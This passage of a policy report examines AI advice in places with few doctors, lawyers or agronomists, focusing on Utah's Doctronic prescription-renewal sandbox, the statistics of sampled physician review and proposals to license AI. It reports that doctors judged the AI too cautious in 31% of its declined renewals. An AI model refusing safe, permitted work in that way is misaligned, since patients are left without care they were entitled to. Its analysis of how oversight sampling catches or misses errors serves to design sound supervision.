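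The closest randomised evidence comes from small businesses in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which a random half of 640 owners received an AI business adviser on WhatsApp. On average, it had no clear effect on profits and revenue. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. If the effects on farmers differed in the same way, a chatbot could raise average harvests and still harm the farmers who were already struggling.

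### Do newer models change the results?

Most of these studies tested models that were old by the time the results came out. The Lagos study appeared in November 2026 but tested ChatGPT-3.5 in March 2024.

| Study | Who used the AI | Model | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munnee and colleagues | Health workers | ChatGPT-3.5 | 4 years |
| Bean and colleagues | The public | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | More than 2½ years |
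| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinical officers | GPT-4o, May 2025 version | 2½ years; 1½ for this version |
| Korom and colleagues | Clinical officers | GPT-4o | 2½ years |
| Rutunda and colleagues | Nobody; written questions | Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o and three others | Nearly 2 to 3 years |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Health workers | Not named | At least 1½ years |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Nobody; written cases | ChatGPT Health | 11 months |
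| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Nobody; written cases | Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 to 12 months |

Newer models are much more capable and would probably beat most of these on written cases. It is less certain how much their users would gain. In the Oxford trial, the models alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so better diagnosis could hardly have closed the gap between the models and their users. A model that asked the right follow-up questions and gave one clear instruction might have. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let newer models answer freely, 60% of the answers made the urgency depend on something the patient was asked to check or report. That could help a user who replies, but a test with only one message cannot show whether it does.

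In Kano, the model's comments improved only slightly when the researchers gave it the doctor's description of the patient instead of the health worker's. Missing information was therefore only part of the problem, and a stronger model might have used the same notes better. No one has repeated the trial with a stronger model, so neither the older results nor higher benchmark scores show whether current AI would help.

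### A doctor, a health worker or no help at all

The same result can look like a failure or a success depending on what it is compared with. For the patients in Kano, doctors judged how many of the health workers' plans would have raised a patient's risk of lasting harm compared with the doctor's own plan.

| Who plans the treatment | Patients per 100 at added risk of lasting harm |
|---|---|
| Doctor | 0, by definition |
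| Health worker with AI | About 8 |
| Health worker alone | About 9 |
| Nobody | Not measured; suppose 12 |

The worker with AI puts eight more people at risk than the doctor does, and a regulator who makes that comparison might refuse to allow the AI. But the difference between the same worker with and without AI is at most one patient and may be due to chance, so there is little reason to ban the AI or to pay much for it.

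The last row is an assumption. The doctors considered 24 patients in 100 seriously ill, and the example supposes that half of them would face lasting harm without treatment. On that basis, the worker with AI protects four people, but the worker alone would have protected three of them, so the AI accounts for one at most. If only six people would face lasting harm without treatment, both kinds of plan would look worse than doing nothing, so the comparison with no help depends on a number that nobody measured.

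Using a professional as the standard protects people who cannot judge advice for themselves, which was the original argument for licensing. It also answers the objection that poor and rural people should not have to accept second-class care. AI adds another reason for a high standard, because a flawed model can repeat the same mistake to millions of users, while a careless doctor harms only their own patients. However, AI should be compared with real professionals, who also make mistakes. In Kano, the doctors ordered an anaemia test for only four of the 49 patients who turned out to be anaemic.

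A government with a limited budget may have to choose between paying village workers and paying for an AI service, so a lay adviser is the natural comparison. Trials have linked health workers who follow a protocol to fewer child deaths, and there is no comparable evidence for any chatbot. Tests that compare written answers also leave out the physical part of a health worker's job, which a chatbot can only tell the parent to do.

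Comparing AI with no help reflects the position of a parent who has neither a doctor nor a village worker, and Utah's legal sandbox similarly judged risks against people's existing options. But people without an adviser still do something. The control group in the Oxford trial looked things up and did at least as well as the chatbot users. A worried parent with no advice might go to the clinic, while one reassured by a chatbot might stay at home. Farmers may already get text messages from an extension service, which have had modest benefits at low cost. A ministry might also use the chatbot as a reason not to hire a nurse, then justify keeping it because no nurse is available.

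The comparison should therefore depend on the decision. A regulator considering whether to block a service should ask what its users would do without it. A ministry thinking of giving AI to its health workers should compare their work with and without it, as the Kano study did. If the ministry wants to replace a clinic with AI, it should compare the AI with the clinic.

### Harms that these studies would miss

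Rare, serious harms are the hardest to detect. In the Penda trial, independent reviewers attributed none of the serious illnesses or deaths to the AI. That is reassuring, but the main analysis included only 4,693 patients in the AI group. If the AI had seriously harmed one patient in 1,560, a group that size would still have had about a one in 20 chance of including no such case. Over a million consultations, the same rate would harm about 640 people. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

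Penda's patients also had a clinician who could reject bad advice. When experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, they judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A parent alone with a phone would have no one to catch such advice. A supervised tool's safety record is therefore weak evidence of how safe the same model would be without supervision.

Some harms take longer to appear than the 14 days of the Penda trial. A patient who wrongly stops blood pressure treatment may have a stroke years later. Other harms fall on people outside the study. Unnecessary antibiotics encourage resistance across the whole district, too much pesticide can run into a neighbour's stream, and a tenant's meritless filings cost the other side money. Clinic studies also miss people who stayed at home because a chatbot had reassured them.

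Averages can hide mistakes that affect one group. If a speech model makes errors on a minority dialect, everyone who speaks it may get bad advice while overall accuracy stays high. Short trials may also miss changes in users. A health worker who relies on AI for years could lose the ability to notice a sick child without it, such as when the phone has no signal.

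## Could AI work under a distant supervisor, as a village health aide does?

An Alaskan health aide treats some conditions alone under standing orders and calls a clinician in a distant town about the rest. AI could work under similar remote supervision, with a protocol, a list of permitted acts and a professional who checks its decisions. That would protect patients only if the supervisor could catch its mistakes. The most detailed test so far is in Utah, where the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions since January 2026.

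### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Doctronic offers a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Renewing a prescription generally takes a licensed prescriber, which is a nuisance for someone with a stable chronic illness and no doctor nearby. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend such rules while a company tests an AI product. This program, called a regulatory sandbox, is separate from the state's sandbox for legal services.

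The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, state officials and Doctronic's chief executive signed it in October 2025. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice over the renewals as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The division also relaxes some telehealth rules.

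The AI may renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A schedule lists the 192 drugs it may renew, which range from vitamin E to blood thinners.

The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network of prescription records. The AI then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves the renewal. It must pass the case to a doctor licensed in Utah if the case is complicated, the information conflicts, or Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who can see that an AI issued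 the renewal.

Each month Doctronic must tell the state how many requests the AI accepted and refused, and how often doctors agreed with it. The company must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. Either side may end the agreement at any time and for any reason, after which Doctronic loses its protection.

### Three stages of review

For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of the cases the AI passed to a doctor.

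The signed text sets the first stage at 250 patients in total, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), in JAMA Health Forum, gives the same figure. Some accounts describe a much larger stage. *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, from the law firm Hooper Lundy, puts it at 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would mean at least 2,250 reviews across the nine classes on Doctronic's list. The actual requirement is little more than one patient per drug. Since most patients take the common drugs, doctors could finish the first stage without reviewing any renewals of some less common ones.

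Accounts of the second stage also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a review of a 10% sample, but the signed text requires doctors to review every case.

The agreement lists the measures doctors should track, such as how often they agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark. State officials have since said that the AI must be shown to be consistently safe in one stage before the next begins, which leaves the decision to their judgement.

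### Who answers for a harmful renewal

An injured patient can still sue, because the agreement does not waive the legal remedies of people the AI harms. Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance for the AI. But in its terms of service, the company told users that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In a May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

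Each renewal also carries the name of a human prescriber. The state promises not to discipline that person for relying on the AI, provided they only act as the named prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient or another clinician. A doctor who called a patient about a worrying answer would lose this protection. A patient could still try to sue the doctor, because the promise covers only professional discipline. But a complaint to the licensing authority about a doctor who approved thousands of renewals unread would probably fail. The pharmacist can see from the name that a professional is responsible for the prescription, but the agreement removes one of the main reasons for that professional to review it.

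### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, to suspend the programme immediately. The signatories complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical assessment. A patient whose prescription is renewed without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

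The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the board's role is advisory. The state invited the board to review the data and comment on future proposals, and the two sides later set up a joint working group.

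The reply answered the demand for immediate suspension well. But in the later stages, doctors would review each prescription soon after it was issued, and then review only a random sample. A patient could therefore still receive the drug before any doctor had looked at the case, which was the board's objection. The consumer group Public Citizen raised the same objection in May. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) argues that a renewal often depends on whether the patient's condition has changed or a laboratory test is overdue.

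The May memorandum concedes that a patient's full medical history matters most in long-term illness, and that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected but not their blood pressure or kidney function. It argues that ordinary practice is no better. Doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist may already supply up to 30 days of many drugs in an emergency without asking the prescriber. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. If Doctronic could serve only patients whose records it could retrieve or who agreed to a video visit, it would turn away some of the people with the fewest alternatives. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video visit, and ask those who decline why.

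The office also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. It would require patients taking certain blood thinners to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. These changes are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the memorandum's claim that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

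### The first results

Doctronic's own doctors supplied the data for the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare, and the state has since begun an independent review. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate.

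This count is generous, because adding a third doctor could only raise the figure. In the other 3%, neither doctor thought the information justified a renewal, though the patients would not necessarily have come to harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's update after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, records no serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements between the AI and the doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. It also reports no robust evidence of benefit yet.

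The AI did not recommend renewal in the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning would help patients whose safe renewals the AI now delays. But it would also change the system that the doctors were testing, and the agreement does not require the count of 250 patients to restart after a change.

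### Legion Health and the position at the end of 2026

Utah's second agreement of this kind is with Legion Health and covers psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI may not renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) or controlled substances. It must pass the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

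Legion's agreement sets pass marks, unlike Doctronic's. Doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review beforehand, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Doctronic's 91% would fail the first test, and its 97% would too if the state measured agreement in the same way.

In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots, which ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists as first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The acne service, Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals because its AI chooses a drug the patient has not had before. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service will have three stages of physician review. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's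 health* (Vaidya, 2026) says the new pilots could eventually run without human review.

Utah seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Its contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), forbids terms of service that disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The company must submit its terms to the state before launch and share data with outside auditors the state has vetted.

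*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage in early November, ten months after launch. A licensed practitioner was therefore still authorising every request, and the pilot had not yet tested AI renewals without a doctor's prior approval. The original 12-month term ended in October. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, which the state has presumably granted but does not seem to have published. The FDA, the federal drug regulator, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

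On 24 November Utah published a draft law for the 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of a specific output for a specific person before it reaches them. Sampling, checking afterwards, and review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time do not count. Only Doctronic's first stage meets that definition. The second and third stages could continue only under a temporary sandbox agreement, which could not waive malpractice liability.

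### How many harmful renewals would doctors find?

If doctors review one renewal for each of the first 250 patients and find nothing harmful, the true rate of harmful renewals could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, so a system that harmed 12 patients in every 1,000 would still pass about one time in 20. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit for the true rate after *n* cases with no errors is about 3 divided by *n*, or 1.2% for 250 cases. A clean record in the next 1,000 cases would lower the limit to about 0.3%.

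If the true rate were one harmful renewal in 1,000, doctors would have only a 22% chance of seeing one in the first stage and a 63% chance in the second. In the third stage, 10,000 renewals would contain about ten harmful ones. A 5% sample would miss each with a probability of 0.95 and all ten with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so it would have a 40% chance of including at least one. A 10% sample would have a 65% chance. For a 95% chance, doctors would have to read about 26% of all renewals.

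These figures assume exactly ten harmful renewals among the 10,000, a random sample, and a doctor who recognises every harmful renewal in it. The last assumption is optimistic. If doctors recognise only half of the harmful renewals they review, the chance of finding at least one falls to 22% with a 5% sample and 40% with a 10% sample. Even when doctors find some, they will usually find only one or two of the ten, after the patients have received the drugs.

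A sample that concentrates on risky drugs can find many more of the harmful renewals. If all ten involved one blood thinner that made up 200 of the 10,000 renewals, doctors could find every one by reading those 200 cases. The 5% random sample requires reading 500 cases and will probably find none. The May proposals also single out blood thinners, although they add questions and doctor's visits rather than extra reviews.

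A larger sample would not solve the problem of missing information, because the reviewing doctors judge a renewal by what the AI has collected. If a patient on a blood thinner doesn't mention black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the AI and the doctor will both see a reassuring history and agree. Studies in Nigeria and Kenya have shown that AI can improve clinical records without clearly improving results for patients. Doctronic's supervisors could test for missing information by comparing the AI's notes with later hospital records, or with what a random group of patients say by telephone.

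### How an aide differs from software

Prescription renewals suit software because a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug. A child with a new fever is much harder to assess. A health aide can count the child's breaths, look in its ears and see whether it is limp, while software has to ask a worried parent to do these things and describe what they find. Even for renewals, the May memorandum notes that a text conversation lacks the physical examination of an emergency department and the memory of a pharmacist who knows the customer. So if the Utah pilot succeeds, it will provide little evidence about whether AI can diagnose children.

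An aide also knows the village. She may know that a patient can't read the label or that a family has no way to travel this week, and she can knock on the door the next morning. Software can send a reminder, but it can't tell whether someone who ignores it is busy or unconscious. But software is available at night and in several languages, and some patients would rather tell a program than a neighbour that they are pregnant or have been drinking.

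Software keeps better records than an aide does. Doctronic must log every decision point. In the St. Mary's case, the mother never saw the aide's note about coming back the next day, and an AI could give every parent that instruction in writing. But the logs mainly help the company and the state. The agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from the telehealth rule that requires a provider to keep medical records and make them available to the patient, so an injured patient might have to go to court to get the evidence.

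The greatest difference between an aide and an AI is how far a mistake spreads. Alaska's aides handle about 300,000 encounters a year, or roughly 600 each if there are still about as many aides as in 2016. If one aide misunderstood the treatment for a condition that accounts for 2% of visits, she would treat about 12 patients a year incorrectly, and a colleague or a visiting instructor might notice. If all the aides relied on software with the same flaw, they would treat about 6,000 patients a year incorrectly.

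But software is also easier to correct. A developer can fix the flaw for everyone at once, and complete logs can be used to find all 6,000 patients, whereas nobody could reconstruct what every aide had told every family. Supervisors of an AI therefore need powers that an aide's supervisor rarely uses. They should be able to require a new round of full review after each important update and make the company contact every patient whom an error may have affected. Utah's office can change the safety plan or cancel the agreement, but the agreement doesn't explicitly provide for repeating the full review or contacting patients.

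### Supervision where there are few doctors

Utah is short of doctors by American standards, but Doctronic could still hire enough of them to check every case for ten months. Suppose an AI service handles 400 consultations a day in a district with one doctor, and each review takes three minutes. The doctor would need 20 hours a day to review every case, or one hour to review a 5% sample.

Sampling would take less of the doctor's time than handling the cases that the AI can't settle. If the AI passed on 28% of its cases, the share of requests that Doctronic's AI did not approve, the doctor would receive 112 a day. At three minutes each, these would take more than five and a half hours, and speaking to the patients would take longer. A ministry could reduce the load by letting the AI decide more of these cases, but it is most likely to be wrong on them.

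Someone with less training than a doctor could do much of the reviewing. Clinical officers are an obvious choice in Kenya, and experienced nurses could do it elsewhere. Many African countries have qualified health workers who are unemployed, so the obstacle may be salaries rather than a lack of people. Reviewing would still cost far more than the AI, as the Rwandan study of community health workers' questions showed.

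A reviewer also has to be able to spot a bad answer, which the health workers in Kano struggled to do. A ministry could test its reviewers by adding cases with known mistakes to the queue, without telling them which ones, and counting how many they catch. The sampling calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful case, and this measured rate would replace that assumption.

Doctors in another country could review a sample of the AI's advice over the internet. They would need permission to practise where the patient lives, and would have to know the local language and which drugs the nearest clinic stocks. An accredited organisation could take responsibility instead of an individual, as Kenya allows for paralegals. The international guidelines for community animal health workers accept a local official as the supervisor if no veterinarian is available. An official could confirm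 that an AI had followed its protocol, but probably couldn't tell whether the protocol had missed something in a particular patient.

Requiring a doctor to review every case would rule out most of these arrangements. India requires a registered doctor to deliver the final advice on telemedicine platforms. Under a law like Utah's draft, the doctor with 400 cases a day could not provide meaningful review, so the service would depend on a temporary agreement indefinitely. Reviewing every case is a reasonable way to protect patients who have another option. Where patients have no alternative, a regulator might do better to require full review for a short list of dangerous decisions and accept review of a sample of the rest.

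The AI's protocol must also specify what happens when nobody is available to take a difficult case. Doctronic can pass a patient to a doctor on its own staff. A village service may only be able to tell a sick child's parent to start a day's journey, and it should explain what to do on the way. For example, the international protocol for sick children has the village worker give a first dose before the family leaves if the child has certain danger signs.

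### A legal or farming version

A legal service could begin with tasks about as routine as a prescription renewal, such as checking whether a landlord's notice gave the tenant enough days to pay. The tenant would upload the notice, and the software would compare it with the court's file, much as Doctronic checks Surescripts. The software would pass the case to a lawyer if the hearing was only days away, the documents conflicted or the tenant mentioned violence at home.

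Reviewing cases afterwards would help much less in law than in medicine. A doctor who finds a bad prescription renewal in time can tell the patient to stop taking the drug, but a tenant who has missed a deadline or lost the hearing may not get another chance. A lawyer should therefore approve court papers before the tenant files them, at least until there is good evidence that the software gets them right. In the Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta, which has one civil legal aid lawyer, this would limit the service to the number of filings that lawyer can read.

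The lawyer should also review cases in which the software found no defence, because complaints rarely reveal a missed defence. Doctronic's reports are a model for this because they cover refusals as well as approvals. The lawyer could also use court records to see which tenants kept their homes, a check that Utah's pilot lacks.

A farming service could automate part of the supervision by having software block any recommended dose above the limit on the product's label. That check wouldn't catch a wrong diagnosis or a dose too weak to work, so an agronomist would need to look at the farmer's photographs before the service recommended spraying for an unfamiliar pest. The service could also leave out the most hazardous products, as plant clinics do.

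If a new insect appeared in one valley and the AI misidentified it as a familiar one, every farmer there might get the same wrong advice in the same week. A random sample of the AI's advice from the whole country could easily miss this, so the agronomist should draw a separate sample for each district and each major pest. The agronomist should also telephone some of the farmers after the harvest, because the AI's log records its advice but not whether the crop survived. The service would also need a way to send corrections quickly, since farmers often spray a few days after asking about a pest, and a message before then could prevent the loss.

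## Could an AI service hold a limited licence of its own?

A service that needs doctors to review its cases can grow only as fast as the supply of reviewers. A limited licence would remove that constraint for a short list of tasks by letting the AI perform them without anyone approving each decision. Several American proposals would create something like this, but they differ on whether the state would license a company, a piece of software or a single task.

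### A company as a health provider

The most detailed proposal is *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), the Cicero Institute's model bill for state legislatures. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, founded the institute. Version 2.0 dates from August 2026 and version 2.1 from 25 September. The physician Azra Bihorac describes version 2.1 in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), and her account matches version 2.0 on the main points.

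The licence would go to a company, which would become a new type of health provider. The licence would specify how much the company's AI may do alone. At the second-highest level, the AI could diagnose and treat patients, but a clinician could intervene. At the highest level, "fully autonomous", it would need no human involvement in individual cases. At both levels, it could order tests and prescribe any drug except controlled substances.

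A new licence is provisional for at least two years, unless the company earns an early upgrade. The state has 30 days to tell an applicant that its application is incomplete, then 90 days to decide, or 120 if the plan needs a full ethics review. If the state misses the deadline, the company gets a provisional licence by swearing that it meets the requirements on insurance, safety and reporting. That automatic licence lasts 90 days or until the state decides, whichever comes first.

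To get a full licence, the company would have to show that its AI performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider in the same field. State officials would set the benchmarks. They could also cap the number of patients during the provisional period or require physicians to confirm a set number of decisions, as Utah did with Doctronic. But the bill requires neither step and sets no minimum number of patients for the test.

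The company must carry malpractice insurance, post a bond of at least $50,000 and appoint a licensed physician as medical director. The director oversees safety protocols and referrals but is not automatically liable for what the AI tells a patient. The bill caps what patients can recover for pain and suffering, at an amount each state would choose, while the company is in the provisional scheme and substantially complies with the rules. The cap does not apply after gross negligence or worse.

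The bill also restricts the regulator. The state's licensing director would make the decisions, advised by a nine-member board that the governor appoints and can dismiss at will. A new rule that materially narrowed what AI providers may do would need six of the board's nine votes and written findings that it was the least restrictive way to address a risk to patients. No other licensing board could restrict a licensed AI service or discipline a professional for lawfully relying on one.

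Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither state passed one, according to Nonalgorithmic. Iowa's *House Study Bill 766* would have let an 11-member board grant the licences itself, whereas the August text makes the board advisory. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted the proposal as a draft titled the *Clinical AI Services Act*. The draft becomes official ALEC policy only if ALEC's board approves it.

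### Which chatbots would need the licence?

Many of today's chatbots would not need a licence. Software would be exempt if it only provides information, or if it suggests how to prevent illness or manage a chronic, non-critical condition. An AI that advises on critical or urgent conditions would need a licence if people reasonably rely on it in place of a professional's judgement.

A parent whose child is breathing fast, a day's journey from the nearest clinic, has no professional's judgement to rely on, which suggests that the maker of a chatbot the parent consults would need a licence. But the maker could argue that relying on the chatbot was unreasonable because its terms of use tell people not to treat the output as professional advice. A company that built a fever service and advertised it to parents could hardly make that argument. The specialised service would therefore face more regulation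 than the general-purpose chatbot, as with the FDA's rules on devices.

The bill tries to help people in remote places by letting anyone who lives in an official shortage area use a licensed service, even if the state has limited it to other counties or a fixed number of patients. However, the patient would need a referral or attestation from a licensed physician, which is hard to get where the shortage is worst.

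The bill also conflicts with federal law. It classifies autonomous AI as a professional service, which states regulate, and allows some services to operate without FDA clearance. But a state cannot decide what counts as a medical device under federal law, and by its own terms the bill authorises nothing that federal law expressly prohibits. A company with a state licence to diagnose pneumonia might therefore still need the FDA's permission.

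### Authority for a single function

The AMA, the American doctors' association, published its own framework on 13 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic quotes its principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework's four questions cover which tasks an AI agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for it.

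A footnote in the framework defines "licensure" as permission for an AI system "to operate in a defined clinical capacity" and distinguishes this from a licence to practise medicine. Under this definition, a system might gain authority to adjust the dose of one blood pressure drug in adults. It would not become a provider with a general power to treat high blood pressure, and evidence about the first drug would not entitle it to prescribe a second.

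In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, according to an AMA press release. A resolution submitted to one of its sections in March (AMA, 2026) went further and proposed model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The October framework is somewhat more open because it describes how an AI agent could earn clinical authority.

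### An examination and a residency for software

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and three co-authors propose that a generative AI system first pass tests of defined competencies, then work under supervision at an accredited health system, much as a new doctor does in residency. According to Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, a licence would then specify what the system may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of the permitted functions to allow, as it does for a surgeon.

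The system would retake updated tests every year. Regulators could put it on probation, require a fix or revoke its licence, and they would publish a database of disciplined models. For riskier functions, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable. Developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy.

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) proposes a federal office to run a similar scheme. Alon Bergman, also at Pennsylvania, described to Penn LDI how the scheme might work in a rural health centre that has lost most of its physicians. The AI would have to match the median score of recent candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialist exams. Clinicians would then review its work with a set number of patients. If it did well, it might get a one- or two-year licence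 to take histories and recommend next steps at that centre, but not to prescribe alone.

Bergman argues that AI adds capacity only if it handles some care by itself, and that giving it to existing clinicians cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors because the number of clinicians still limits how many patients they can see.

The examination is the weakest part of this plan. A medical licensing exam, like the written cases in the Oxford trial, supplies the facts that patients leave out. The supervised period would reveal more, provided the patients were similar to those the AI would later advise. Hospitals with the expertise to supervise an AI tend to have laboratories and specialists on site. Good results there would be weak evidence that the AI would work well in a village where the parent has to count the child's breaths. Bergman himself treats local testing as essential.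 He cites a sepsis warning system from the software company Epic to show that a vendor's good results may not carry over to another hospital's patients. But a village clinic has no committee to carry out the tests.

### The Healthy Technology Act

In January 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act, in the US Congress. Under federal law, only a practitioner licensed to administer a prescription drug may prescribe it. The bill would let AI count as such a practitioner if the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the AI and a state statute authorises it to prescribe the drug.

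The bill would therefore remove one federal obstacle for states that want to license AI, but it would not license any AI itself. Unlike the Cicero bill, it would always require the FDA's involvement. It contains no rules on supervision, insurance or compensation, so the states would have to write them. It appears to still be in committee, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

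### A promise not to prosecute legal software

*Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026) offers regulators a toolkit for announcing in advance which legal software they will not take action against, an approach that requires no new licence. The IAALS, which designed the model for Utah's legal sandbox, produced the toolkit with Duke University's law and technology centre after consulting more than 250 people. Colorado's attorney regulator adopted the first general policy of this kind in September 2025.

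Under a non-enforcement policy, the regulator states that it will ordinarily not pursue a company or charity for unauthorised practice if its tool meets published conditions. This differs from a no-action letter, which covers one applicant's facts. Bednarz and colleagues suggest that a policy could favour software built for a narrow legal purpose, with guidance from lawyers and a way to refer difficult cases, over general-purpose chatbots.

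A regulator can adopt a policy quickly and revise it as the software changes. But the regulator can also withdraw the policy without legislation, and its successors and other enforcement bodies are not bound by it. The policy is also not a defence in a civil lawsuit, so a charity whose tool advises tenants on eviction could use it to reassure its board, but a tenant who lost a home because of the tool could still sue. The toolkit calls these policies "a bridge, not a destination", and they do not settle who has a duty to the tenant.

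### What a licence would add

People already ask chatbots for advice that a licence would regulate. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act*, a summary for legislators, argues that the alternative to licensed AI is consumer apps with no oversight. This argument is somewhat persuasive where there is no doctor, although the bill would exempt many of those apps.

A licence could also give the patient someone to hold responsible. The developer in the *HeartWise* case was helped by not being a "healthcare provider", a gap the Cicero bill would close. A licensed company would owe a professional duty to any patient its AI treats who reasonably relies on it, and could be liable for breaching that duty. The company would also need insurance. The bill gives $1 million per claim and $3 million in total as an example of adequate cover, but provides that cover should reflect the number of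 patients. The $3 million would pay for only 12 awards as large as the one to the family from St. Mary's, so a widespread error could exhaust it.

The state could suspend the licence without waiting for someone to sue. This matters for people in remote places, who seldom bring claims. Suspending one company's licence would also stop every copy of a faulty system at once.

### Objections from doctors and nurses

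Health workers' unions dispute most of this. In *Healthcare workers warn*, an article from AFT, an American union of teachers and health workers, the trainee family doctor Michael Massey says of the Cicero bill, "It doesn't seem like there would be any accountability." That is too strong, given the duty, the insurance and the power to revoke the licence. But losing a licence ends a doctor's career, while a company can close and sell its model to another company. Nonalgorithmic adds that a regulator can examine a doctor and ask them to explain a decision. Under the Cicero bill, software makes the decision and the only physician involved has legal protection.

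A regulator may also hesitate to suspend a company that serves thousands of people who have no other adviser. The bill requires a plan to transfer patients' data within 72 hours if the company fails, but transferring the data would not give those patients another doctor.

Vicky Byrd, who heads the Montana Nurses Association, warns that AI would give hospitals "one more reason not to invest in safe staffing", especially in rural areas. Massey expects fewer doctors to choose primary care if AI takes over the visits. Both have jobs or members to protect, but so did the doctors who objected to village health workers, and those doctors' worry about permanent second-class care had some merit. The Cicero Institute replies that shortages are already harming patients and that delay does harm too. A state could accept this argument and still forbid clinics from filling vacant clinicians' posts with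 AI, as Congress did for dental therapists.

The bill's stated purpose is to keep regulation from protecting the economic interests of existing professions, but its voting rule creates the opposite risk. Four of the nine board members are at-large experts in fields such as health technology, AI, ethics and patient safety. If those four voted together, they could block a restriction that every clinician on the board and the public member supported. The membership provisions do not exclude people who work for AI companies. Requiring only a simple majority and banning members with a financial stake would guard against capture by either side.

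The evidence threshold is also too low. The bill presumes that AI services are authorised unless someone identifies a specific, documented risk, but a trial as small as Doctronic's first stage could easily miss a rare harm. If a service makes autonomous decisions that can kill, the company should have to show that it is safe before the state lifts the review, and an independent body should measure its safety.

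### Three draft licences

The three people in the first section had a child with a fever, an eviction hearing in ten days and a sprayer to fill. A limited licence for each might look like this:

| Service | May do alone | May not do | Must refer |
|---|---|---|---|
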